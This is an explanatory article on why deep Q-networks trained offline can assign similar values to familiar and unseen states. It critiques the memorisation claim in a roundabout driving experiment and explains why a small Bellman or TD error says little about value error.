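# Value-function memorisation in deep Q-learning: why learned values can be similar for seen and unseen states

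## Learning values from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and learns from the rewards that follow. Many of its methods train a neural network to predict how much reward lies ahead, then pick the action with the highest prediction. Value-function memorisation is a label for one way these predictions fail, in which a network trained on recorded experience gives an unfamiliar situation much the same value as a familiar one, even though the unfamiliar one earns far less reward. The label comes from Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, who saw the pattern in a simulated driving task and took it as a sign of memorising. That reading may or may not be right, because a network can produce similar values for several reasons,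 only some of which involve memory. Other researchers also use the word "memorisation" for different measurements.

### States, actions and returns

An agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a reward and a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. The *return*, or return-to-go, is the sum of the rewards it collects from a given state onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

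G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example chain of three states, A, B and C, an agent can choose *Go* or *Quit* in each state. *Go* moves the agent to the next state and gives a reward of 0, except at C, where it ends the episode and gives a reward of 10. *Quit* ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at A and always chooses *Go* receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return from A is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

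A *value function* predicts the return from a state. A *Q-function* predicts it from a state and a first action, assuming the agent follows some policy afterwards. If the agent chooses as well as possible after that first action, the Q-values of the chain are these:

| State | Go | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

The values depend on the policy. For an agent that always quits at B, going at A is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Q-learning is designed to learn the best policy's values, which are the ones in the table, because an agent that has them right can act well by choosing the action with the larger value in each row.

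### The Q-learning target

The agent has to learn the values in this table. It could play many episodes to the end and average the returns, but Q-learning uses a shortcut based on a relation between neighbouring states. The value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. At B, this gives 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents this relation as the condition any optimal Q-function must meet.

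So the algorithm takes a recorded transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′), computes the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards it. If the episode ended, the target is just r. Suppose every entry starts at 0, the algorithm sweeps through the six possible transitions from A to C, and it replaces each entry by its target. After the first sweep, *go* at C has its correct value of 10. *Go* at B becomes 9 on the second sweep. *Go* at A passes through 0.9 and reaches 8.1 on the third. Using a current prediction as part of the target in this way is *bootstrapping*, and learning a value function from bootstrapped targets is *temporal-difference learning*.

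A table works for three states, but driving has far too many. If ten vehicles surround a car and each can be in any of twenty positions, there are about ten trillion arrangements, most of which will never appear in any recording. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that takes in a state and outputs one value per action, using the same adjustable weights for every state. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, dates the breakthrough to 2013, when faster graphics processors let a simple network learn Atari games from screen pixels.

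The network's weights, θ, change so as to reduce a squared loss, averaged over transitions. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, write it as

L(θ) = [Q(s, a; θ) − (r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ′))]².

The second set of weights, θ′, belongs to the *target network*, an older copy of the first. Without it, a step that raises the value of B would probably also raise the value of C, because the two share weights, and the target for B would move as the prediction approached it. Levine and colleagues describe refreshing the copy at intervals, such as every thousand iterations. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, update it as a slow running average instead. Neither method restores the guarantees that Q-learning has with a table. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement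 Learning*, lists assuming that those guarantees transfer to networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls, though Levine and colleagues report that large networks tend to converge in practice.

The *Bellman error* is the difference between the network's prediction and the expected reward plus the discounted next prediction, so it largely compares the network's predictions with each other. The *value error* is the difference between a prediction and the true expected return. Training is designed to reduce the Bellman error, and only at the recorded transitions.

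### Why a fixed dataset leaves errors in place

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset and cannot add to it. The data was recorded from an earlier policy, perhaps a human driver or an old controller. This approach is useful in medicine or driving, where trying things out can hurt people. Levine and colleagues obtain a basic offline method with one small change to ordinary Q-learning, setting the number of new data-collection steps to zero.

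Errors in the estimated values have larger consequences when the dataset is fixed. Suppose the recordings from the chain contain only *go*. The network still outputs a value for *quit* at C; suppose it is 20. The maximum in the target selects this value, so the estimate for *go* at B drifts towards 18 and the estimate for *go* at A towards 16.2. An agent that could still interact with the chain would eventually quit at C, receive 1, and lower the estimate. Offline, no transition in the dataset contradicts the 20, and the maximum tends to select overestimates like this one. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which an offline agent's return first rose and then fell sharply during training. More data did not generally prevent the fall, which is why they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

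An unseen state causes a different problem from an unseen action in a seen state. Add a state D to the world that the recordings never visit. Because D is never the next state in a recorded transition, its value never enters a target and cannot corrupt the values of A, B and C. The loss doesn't include D's value anywhere else either. Levine and colleagues note that a shift in actions harms training, while a shift in states harms the trained agent's performance when it acts. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that updates happen only at recorded state-action pairs and every other value changes only through generalisation. The value of D therefore depends on the weights fitted to the other states. If D looks like C, the network may output 10 for *go* there. If *go* at D actually earns no reward, the value error is 10, but the training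 loss can still be zero.

Much of offline reinforcement learning research concerns unseen actions. For example, conservative Q-learning, the method used in the driving task, lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. Mao and colleagues argue that unseen states have had too little attention. They say an agent can reach one when it takes an unreliable action, when the environment starts or develops differently by chance, or when something outside pushes it, such as wind on a robot.

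An agent that reaches unfamiliar states may stay in them. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that copies recorded optimal actions and errs with probability ε on familiar states. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where ε no longer applies. If the learner can gather more labelled data under its own policy, the bound grows only as Hε. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake respectively, ignoring a constant factor.

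### Rare states, new combinations and new elements

Mao and colleagues define an out-of-distribution state as one that the agent can reach but that has zero probability density in the dataset. Many writers also include states that appear very rarely in the dataset. This broader definition obscures the difference between absent and rare states, which Duan and colleagues distinguish by treating each state as a combination of basic elements.

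Suppose every recording in a traffic dataset shows either two cars near the agent (99 per cent of recordings) or two bicycles (1 per cent). Two bicycles are then a *rare state*. A car with a bicycle is an *out-of-combination state*, because the recordings show both kinds of vehicle but never together. A car with a lorry contains a *wholly new element*, because no recording shows a lorry.

One theoretical measure separates the rare case from the others. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines it as the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data distribution contains it. If two bicycles and a given action occur together twenty times as often under the new policy as in the recordings, the ratio is 20, and a larger dataset of the same kind will help. For the car with the bicycle, the denominator is zero, and more recordings from the same streets will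 not change that. Duan and colleagues point out that a more exploratory recording policy will not either, if the training environment never produces the mixture. The learner does have experience of each part separately. For the lorry it lacks even this, and Duan and colleagues regard the problem as ill-posed without a further assumption, such as a known distance between states.

Whether a state is "out-of-combination" depends on what counts as an element, and Duan and colleagues allow different choices for the same environment. A bicycle in the left lane may be familiar if the elements are "car" and "bicycle", but it may be new if they are vehicles in particular lanes. The network may not represent the traffic in terms of the chosen elements.

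### What researchers mean by memorisation

Duan and colleagues use "memorisation" to describe the network's outputs. They compare its predicted values in familiar and out-of-combination states, then compare the predictions for out-of-combination states with the returns the agent actually earns there. They treat similar predictions as the sign of memorisation when the returns differ.

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) take one training step on a single transition and record how much the predicted value changes at each of a set of states. They repeat this from the same starting weights for every other transition. The results form a matrix, whose rank is called the "update rank". If a table stored the values, each step would change only one entry, so all off-diagonal entries of the matrix would be zero and it would have full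 rank. If one adjustable number represented the whole value function, each step would change the values of all states together and the rank would be one. A high update rank therefore means that the network stores values more or less state by state. The effect of one state's update on the predictions at other states is called *interference*. Lyle and colleagues measure it on states from the agent's own training, so update rank is not direct evidence about the value of an unseen state.

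In an older usage, "memorisation" describes how agents score on levels they have and haven't trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others, and it calls these agents prone to memorisation. The usual measure is now the *generalisation gap*, the return on training levels minus the return on held-out ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a substantial gap for agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels of the game CoinRun, and a still noticeable one at 16,000.

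*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) uses a suite of generated video games to show that the gap between training and held-out returns needs a reference point, such as the return from random play. In one game, heist, longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play. The held-out return did not change, and after the shorter training it had been indistinguishable from random play. The agent had therefore transferred nothing measurable to the held-out levels, which the gap alone would not show.

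These measurements can disagree completely. A network that outputs 9 for *go* and 1 for *quit* in every state gives D the same values as the familiar states, so it counts as memorising on the test of Duan and colleagues. But a step on A moves the values of B, C and D by the same amount, so the network has the lowest possible update rank and memorises least on the measure of Lyle and colleagues. A lookup table gets the opposite results. Updating one state changes no others, so the table is a perfect memoriser on the measure of Lyle and colleagues. But D keeps its starting value, perhaps 0, which is unlike any value the table has learned, so the table shows no sign of memorising on the test of Duan and colleagues.

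Wrong values need not produce a gap in scores either, because an agent that takes the highest-valued action uses only the order of the values. Subtracting 100 from the value of every action in a state does not change its behaviour. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a version of this for very wide networks and test it on a two-jointed arm that trains in four orientations and then has to work in every orientation. They trained networks on values that were too low by up to ten times the maximum return. Test performance stayed close to optimal as long as the errors had the same rotational symmetry as the task.

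Isolated updates are also only loosely linked to the gap. A network with no interference cannot extrapolate, but *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that a lot of interference does not make the extrapolation correct. Bengio and colleagues found that low interference tends to accompany memorisation in temporal-difference learning but good generalisation in image classification, so the same level of interference can indicate opposite outcomes under different training methods.

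A small gap between performance on training and test levels may only mean that the agent performs poorly on both. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) trained six offline methods on a mixture of expert and weaker play from 200 levels per game and tested them on 100 others. The average gap was similar for all six, including conservative Q-learning. The paper describes the typical problem in such settings as underfitting, meaning that the agents had not properly learned the training levels.

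## The roundabout experiment

The remark about memorising comes from a study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Duan and colleagues mainly wanted to show that diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, handle new combinations of familiar elements better than standard reinforcement learning does. Early on, they discuss the values learned by conservative Q-learning (CQL) in one figure and a few lines of text, as a reason to look for an alternative.

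### The traffic and the recordings

The agent drives a car on a roundabout in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator, among four other vehicles that follow fixed rules. In training, the four are either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability. In testing, they are two cars and two bicycles, according to *Toward Fast and Generalizable Decision-Making with Diffusion Models* (Duan, 2025), a master's thesis that covers the same experiment.

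The agent observes a list of vehicles, so it does not have to identify them from images. The list gives each vehicle's position and speed, whether it is visible, and whether it is a car or a bicycle. A simulated car is two and a half times as long as a bicycle and moves about six times as fast. Duan and colleagues changed the starting positions so that the slow bicycles would still meet the agent.

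Training and test observations can coincide even when the agent sees other vehicles, although Duan argues that this happens only when it sees no vehicle but its own car. When both bicycles are out of sight, the agent observes two cars, and it can observe the same two cars in all-car traffic when the other two cars are out of sight. No network could distinguish these situations from the observation alone, so similar values there would not indicate a fault.

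The recordings come from agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method. A PPO agent practises in the simulator with two networks. The value network estimates the return, and the policy network learns to favour actions that turn out better than the estimate. Duan and colleagues trained one agent among cars and another among bicycles, then discarded the failed trajectories and kept 320,000 successful ones of 12 steps each, a total of 3.84 million steps.

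Two of the methods in the comparison learn by imitating these drives and do not predict a return. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to output the recorded action for each state. The *conditional diffusion model* starts from random noise and refines it over 80 rounds into an eight-step plan of states and actions. The agent carries out the first action, then plans again. The model is "conditional" because it also receives the vehicle types as a separate input.

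The PPO agent in the comparison learned by driving in both kinds of traffic, over 200,000 steps. CQL needs a fixed dataset, but Duan and colleagues do not say which one they used. The successful drives are the only roundabout recordings they describe, so CQL probably learned from those. Their results are averages over three random seeds.

### What the value plot compares

The figure compares CQL's expected Q-values in mixed traffic with the returns the agent earned there, showing successful and failed drives separately. A dashed line marks the expected Q-values in familiar traffic. Because the expected Q-values are similar in mixed and familiar traffic, Duan and colleagues conclude that the Q-function "shows signs of memorizing". They do not quantify the similarity. They attribute the unreliable values to "undertrained regions" of the network but run no experiment to test that explanation.

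The plot doesn't show actual returns for familiar traffic, which is a serious gap. CQL might be just as bad at predicting crashes among four cars as among two cars and two bicycles. Its predictions would then look much the same in both kinds of traffic and be too high before every crash, but the new combination would not be the cause of the errors.

Splitting the drives by outcome also makes the errors hard to interpret. A value is an expected return, so it averages over outcomes that the agent can't foresee. If 64 of 100 drives from a state succeed and return 3.5, and the other 36 crash and return 1.3, the correct value is about 2.7. That looks 1.4 too high compared with the failed drives alone, and 0.8 too low compared with the successful ones. A real value error would be a difference between the prediction and the average return over all drives from similar states.

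The expected Q-values also don't show how the actions rank by value, which determines the action the agent takes. CQL could estimate the average correctly and still choose bad actions.

The thesis adds a similar plot for PPO, and Duan presents this plot as evidence that new combinations are a problem for online methods too. PPO is a useful second case because its training isn't restricted to successful drives. But Duan does not claim that PPO's values show memorisation, and the plot comes without a numerical measure of the value error.

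### Crashes with and without a value function

The table below gives the results in mixed traffic, with standard deviations in brackets. The larger PPO agent appears only in the thesis.

| Method | Parameters | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 75,013 | 37.7 (0.5) | 7.50 (0.03) |
| Larger behaviour cloning | 13.9 million | 37.3 (4.0) | 7.71 (0.3) |
| PPO | 148,998 | 36.0 (5.7) | 8.19 (0.16) |
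| Larger PPO | 27.8 million | 31.7 (1.9) | 8.43 (0.19) |
| Conditional diffusion | 13.5 million | 20.0 (2.5) | 8.81 (0.2) |

Duan and colleagues do not say how many test drives these counts cover. They use 100 rounds in their StarCraft experiments, and the counts would be percentages if they did the same here. CQL appears in their bar chart of crashes and rewards, but they give no exact count for it.

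Behaviour cloning has no value function but crashes about as often as PPO, so an agent can do badly in mixed traffic without learning wrong values.

Another reason PPO's crashes are weak evidence about values is that its value network helps train the policy network but isn't used to choose actions afterwards. The training traffic was never mixed, and the agent doesn't learn during the test, so even a large overestimate of a mixed state's value cannot make PPO crash there. Value errors during training could have left PPO with a poor policy, but those would be errors about familiar traffic. Among the methods compared, only CQL might use its values for mixed states while driving, if it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

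The diffusion model and cloning both learn from successful drives, so better data doesn't explain the diffusion model's advantage. Size doesn't explain it either, because the larger cloning network has slightly more parameters than the diffusion model and still crashes 37 times. When Duan gave the diffusion model random vehicle types as its separate input, crashes rose from 19.7 to 24.3, which is still far fewer than for cloning. The model could still use the true types, which remained in the observation. Even so, much of its advantage seems to remain when the separate input is wrong, and planning several steps at once may account for some of it.

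The roundabout results also lack a baseline, since they include no crash counts for familiar traffic and no agent trained on mixed traffic. Mixed traffic may be inherently harder because fast cars and slow bicycles share the road. If so, some of the 36 crashes would have happened even to an agent trained on it.

The StarCraft experiments do have this baseline. Each agent controls one unit in a battle and learns through a multi-agent version of PPO. With five units a side, agents trained on teams of a single unit type won 58 per cent of rounds with such teams, but only 26 per cent with mixed teams. Agents trained on mixed teams won 64 per cent with mixed teams, so the mixtures weren't harder in themselves. Behaviour cloning's win rate fell almost as far, from 54 to 28 per cent. This is better evidence that new combinations cause failures, but Duan and colleagues report only success rates for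 StarCraft. They compare CQL's values with actual returns only in the roundabout experiment.

### Recordings that contain only successes

If CQL did learn from the successful drives, a simple explanation for its similar values is that it had no examples of low returns caused by crashes.

Consider a simplified version in which every safe step earns a reward of 0.7 and the discount factor is 0.8, the one Duan and colleagues used for PPO. A network that outputs 3.5 for every recorded state and action then has a target of

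0.7 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.5.

The prediction equals its target at every step, so the Bellman error is zero and training does not push the network to recognise cars or learn how close the nearest one is. This assumes that training treats the end of a 12-step recording as a cut-off, with driving continuing afterwards. If it treats the last step as a true ending, the target there is only 0.7, and values should fall towards the end of the drive.

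If this network is driving in mixed traffic, two safe steps before a crash that ends the drive with no further reward, the actual return is 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.26, but the network still predicts 3.5. On a plot like the one for CQL, its values would be the same in familiar and mixed traffic and much too high in the failed drives. The network would fit the paper's description of memorising even though it had stored only one number.

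A flat Q-function would make the same mistake before a crash in all-car traffic. The dataset contains only successes, so there are no crashes against which to check the prediction. The real rewards vary more than in this example, and CQL changes the values of unrecorded actions, so its Q-function need not be this flat. But similar values in recorded and new states are weaker evidence about memorisation when the recorded returns vary less.

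Two checks would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could record the actual returns in all-car and all-bicycle traffic, including failures, and see whether CQL's values fall before crashes. They could also retrain CQL with failed drives from both kinds of traffic. If its values then fell before crashes in those kinds of traffic but stayed high in mixed traffic, the new combination of cars and bicycles would be a much more likely cause. If they fell in mixed traffic too, the lack of failures in the original training data would explain most of the original result.

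### Whether more data could help

Duan and colleagues claim that more exploration or more recordings will not fundamentally solve the problem. They are right that an agent cannot change two of the four cars into bicycles by driving differently.

An agent's prediction for a state can improve even if the agent never visits that state. The agent could learn from recordings of near misses how a car pulling out ahead affects the return, and separately how a bicycle does. Some of what it learns may carry over when both are on the road. The gain could be large if the original recordings contain no failures, but it could also be small, because a car stuck behind a bicycle creates situations that neither kind of training traffic contains. The roundabout experiment does not show how large the gain would be, because it doesn't vary the amount of data or exploration while keeping the method fixed.

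More data of the same kind, such as another million successful drives among cars, would probably add little. The StarCraft results suggest that it helps to change the simulator so that it produces more combinations. Agents trained on random mixtures won 64 per cent of rounds with mixed teams and 54 per cent with single-type teams, a much smaller fall than when agents trained on single-type teams were tested with mixed ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since a random mixture will occasionally contain only one type.

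Duan and colleagues instead call for a more expressive model that generalises better. The diffusion result supports trying other kinds of model, but it doesn't show that better data would fail. The cloning result also suggests that adding parameters is not enough.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, a diffusion model gives every state at least some probability density, including new combinations. The assumptions include that valid states lie along a flat surface within the space of all possible states, and that the model pulls its samples towards this surface. The paper acknowledges that the trained model need not satisfy them. Even if it does, the theorem guarantees only that it can generate a mixed state, not that it will choose a good action in one.

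### Other explanations for the similar values

A dataset without failures is one candidate explanation. The others concern the network and how it learns, and more than one could be at work:

- **No training signal in mixed traffic.** A network can fit the recorded states well and still be wrong about two cars with two bicycles.
- **Falling back on an average.** Unfamiliar inputs may push the output towards a constant that was a good overall guess in training.
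- **Temporal-difference training.** Learning from bootstrapped targets may favour state-by-state storage over a rule that also works in new traffic.
- **Overlapping features.** The network may represent mixed traffic almost as it represents four cars, perhaps because the vehicle type did little to improve its predictions in training.
- **A correction aimed at actions.** CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states, which need not lower its values in a state that is itself new.

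## Why a small training error says little about unseen states

The training loss in the roundabout experiment has no term for mixed traffic, so it can be close to zero whatever values the network outputs there. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a network can fit every transition in a dataset and still have badly wrong values even for the states in that dataset. They study *policy evaluation*, learning the Q-function of one given policy from recordings that another policy may have produced. This is simpler than Q-learning because the target uses the given policy's next action instead of a maximum over actions, which can select overestimates.

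### How the two errors are related

Let Q be the network's prediction and Q^π the true expected return under the policy π. The Bellman error ε and the value error Δ are

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a),

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′, and E averages over chance outcomes. The true values satisfy Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γQ^π(s′, a′)]. Writing Q as Q^π + Δ in the first equation makes the reward and the true values cancel, which leaves

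ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

Apart from the discount, the Bellman error is the change in the value error from one state to the next. It is small if the network is right about both states or wrong about both by a similar amount.

### A perfect fit to wrong values

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero too. The dataset contains one transition, from s₀ to s₁, and nothing about what happens after s₁. With γ = 0.99, suppose the network outputs 10 at s₀ and 10.10 at s₁. The target for s₀ is then

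0 + 0.99 × 10.10 = 10,

to two decimal places. The Bellman error on the dataset is zero, but the value error at s₀ is 10. Values of 1,000 and 1,010 would fit equally well. The opposite can happen too. If the network outputs the correct value of 0 at s₀ and −10.10 at s₁, the Bellman error is 10 although the only recorded state has no value error.

When rewards are small and γ is close to 1, the training error is small only if consecutive states have similar values. So when an agent moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one, the error on that transition can be small even if both values are wrong, as long as they are similar. Only a recorded transition out of the unfamiliar state could reveal the mistake.

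Fujimoto and colleagues prove in general that if the policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to one missing from the dataset, infinitely many wrong Q-functions have zero Bellman error on the whole dataset.

Mixed traffic is a more extreme case than s₁ because the recordings contain a transition into s₁ but none into mixed traffic. A network could therefore have the correct value for every recorded state and still have any value for mixed traffic.

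### Errors that cancel

The Bellman error can be much smaller than the error in the predicted values, even when no transitions are missing. Suppose every prediction is too high by exactly 1. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 everywhere. Now suppose each prediction is instead too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability. The errors at neighbouring states have the same sign half the time, which gives a Bellman error of size 0.01, and opposite signs the other half, which gives 1.99. The average size is 1, a hundred times larger than in the first case, although every prediction is still off by 1.

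The relation also works in reverse:

Δ(s, a) = E[ε] / (1 − γ).

Here the average covers all the state-action pairs that the policy visits from (s, a) onward, giving later pairs less weight. If even one pair is missing, part of the average is unknown.

If the average size of the Bellman error over everything the policy visits is C, the average size of the value error lies between

C / (1 + γ) and C / (1 − γ).

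For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The range is narrower for shorter horizons, and would be about 0.56 to 5 with the discount factor of 0.8 used for PPO in the roundabout experiment. But the bounds require the Bellman error at every state-action pair the policy visits, so they don't limit the value error in mixed traffic.

### Three methods on simulated robots

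Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing three ways to train a value network on five simulated robots. *Bellman residual minimisation* (BRM) reduces the squared Bellman error directly, by adjusting both the prediction and the next prediction inside the target. *Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) adjusts only the prediction and takes the target from an older copy of the network, as Q-learning does. *Monte Carlo regression* fits the observed returns and doesn't bootstrap.

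The simulator and the policy were deterministic, so the researchers could find the true value of a recorded state and action by resetting the simulator to that point and running the policy. They divided the value error by the average true value, so 0.1 means an error of about 10 per cent.

With a million transitions from the policy itself, BRM generally had the lowest Bellman error and Monte Carlo regression the highest. But BRM typically had the highest value error. One might blame missing data, so Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single complete run of 1,000 transitions. These are the average absolute errors for HalfCheetah, the running robot, without the division by the average true value:

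| Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---:|---:|
| BRM | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The order doesn't always reverse. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, Monte Carlo regression had both the lowest Bellman error and the lowest value error. Its Bellman error was close to BRM's (0.09 against 0.12), but BRM's value error was 75 times as large (4.50 against 0.06).

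The researchers then trained on recordings from noisier versions of the policy. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, the recording policy took a random action 30 per cent of the time and added random noise to its other actions. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the normalised value error for Humanoid:

| Noise | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
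|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

BRM's Bellman error fell as the data became less suitable, while its value error rose about tenfold. At the highest noise level, its value errors on the five robots ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 for FQE.

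Among networks trained with BRM and tested on the policy's own states, the Bellman error correlated with value error at between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the robot. But on slightly noisy recordings, the correlation was negative for all five robots, so a lower Bellman error tended to go with a higher value error.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed several HalfCheetah runs in which FQE diverged, so its results look a little better than they should. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on FQE, but it doesn't weaken the case against the Bellman error. The test states came from the same kinds of recording policy as the training states. The experiments therefore show that values can be wrong in familiar states despite a good fit, but they don't measure errors in unfamiliar states such as mixed traffic.

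### Why fitted Q-evaluation can still predict well

FQE does well despite its high Bellman error because it cannot improve the fit by changing the target. Suppose that in the two-state example a table stores the values separately, starting at 10 for s₀ and 0 for s₁. FQE moves the value of s₀ to its target of 0, which is correct. BRM lowers the value of s₀ but also raises the value of s₁, which was already correct, until the Bellman error is zero, at about 4.95 for s₀ and 5.00 for s₁.

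FQE's advantage depends on s₁ starting with an accurate value. If s₁ starts at 10.10 and s₀ at 0, FQE raises s₀ to 10 and copies the whole error, whereas BRM would raise it only to about 5.05. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, an exact FQE update reduces the largest value error in the dataset if the largest average error at the next step, multiplied by γ, is smaller than the current largest error.

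So FQE needs the network to generalise well during training, when its features may still be poor. This was probably easier in the robot experiments, because many recorded actions were close to the ones the network had to evaluate. No such close matches were available for mixed traffic.

Although FQE estimated values accurately, Fujimoto and colleagues found that its loss was no more closely related to value error than the Bellman error was. Like FQE, Q-learning holds its target fixed, but its maximum can select overestimates, so FQE's accuracy may not carry over to CQL.

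### Small errors over many steps

Value errors can also build up over a long task even when the data covers everything. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a "combination lock", a line of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The paper compares ordinary Q-learning, which bootstraps after every step, with a version that adds up 64 rewards before it bootstraps. The two had similar temporal-difference (TD) errors, the differences between predictions and their targets. But ordinary Q-learning had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end.

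Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain the effect with a sum. Without discounting, and with a known value at the end, the value error at a state is exactly the sum of the Bellman errors along the rest of the path. If those errors are random and roughly independent, the typical error at the start of a task with H steps is

√(H × TD loss).

A TD loss of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.1 per step. Over 4,096 steps, these errors typically add up to 6.4 in the starting state's value, or to about 410 if they all have the same sign.

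The formula may underestimate the error. When Xu and colleagues lengthened the lock from 512 to 4,096 states, the error of one-step learning grew by a factor of about 1,000. The formula predicts a factor of 2.8 if the loss stays the same. The errors per step must also have grown, or had the same sign.

The roundabout recordings are only 12 steps long, so this kind of build-up is less likely to explain the similar values there.

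### What held-out transitions can detect

The usual way to check a value function for overfitting is to keep some transitions out of training and compute the TD error on them. This check can detect a real problem. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the same sequence of training steps with different amounts of data and found that the held-out error fell as the data grew, so the networks trained on less data had overfitted. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared several explanations for poor performance on simulated control tasks where the agent could keep collecting data, and identified high held-out TD error as the main cause.

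Even a high held-out error is weak evidence of memorisation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that using more transitions per update lowered the training error of small networks but could raise their held-out error. They attribute this pattern, which resembles memorisation, to poor targets that keep moving. To test this, they trained a second network to fit the first one's targets without influencing them. The second network's held-out error was higher when a small network supplied the targets, whatever the second network's own size.

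A low held-out error is weak evidence about unseen states, because the held-out transitions usually come from the same distribution as the training data, as they did in Fu and colleagues' work. If a random tenth of the roundabout recordings were held out, it would contain all-car and all-bicycle traffic but no mixed traffic.

Even transitions from mixed traffic would reveal only part of the error. Take the simplified roundabout network that always outputs 3.5, starting two safe steps before a crash:

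| Step | Prediction | Actual return | Value error | TD error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First safe step | 3.5 | 1.26 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Second safe step | 3.5 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Crash | 3.5 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.5 |

The value is much too high at all three steps, but the TD error is zero until the crash.

When outcomes are random, a network with wrong values can also have a lower TD error than one with correct values. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to one of two states, where the episode ends with a reward of 0 or 10. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of the action is 4.5 and its target is either 0 or 9. Even perfect predictions have a squared TD error of 20.25 on this step and 0 on the next, an average of about 10.1. If the network instead predicts 2 and 8 for the two final states, the squared errors are 7.29 and 4, and the average falls to about 5.6.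 A researcher who chose the network with the lower held-out error would therefore choose the one that makes the two states' values more similar than they really are.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the general reason. The expected squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and the variance depends on the network's own predictions. More data doesn't remove it.

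Incomplete observations can make value errors even harder to determine. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) describes a proof by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that two environments can produce indistinguishable observations and rewards even though the same predictions have different value errors in each. The roundabout agent doesn't observe every vehicle, so its recordings might not be enough to determine its value errors either.

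### Better validation still needs coverage

Some of these problems can be fixed. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers gave up on the Bellman error too early. They train a second network to predict the average target for each state and action, which removes most of the distortion from chance. They then compare the original predictions with these averages on held-out data.

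They tested the method by using it to choose among trained networks for four Atari games. A score of 0 per cent means picking the five worst policies, and 100 per cent means picking the five best. On Seaquest the method scored 65 per cent, against 47 per cent for the ordinary held-out TD error. On Breakout the scores were 81 and 64 per cent. The method took almost a week per dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

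Zitovsky and colleagues also prove that a small Bellman error implies a small value error if every state-action pair has at least some probability ψ of appearing in the data. The bound multiplies the Bellman error by

1 / (√ψ × (1 − γ)).

If the rarest state-action pair makes up one in 10,000 samples and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000. If a pair never appears, ψ is zero and there is no bound.

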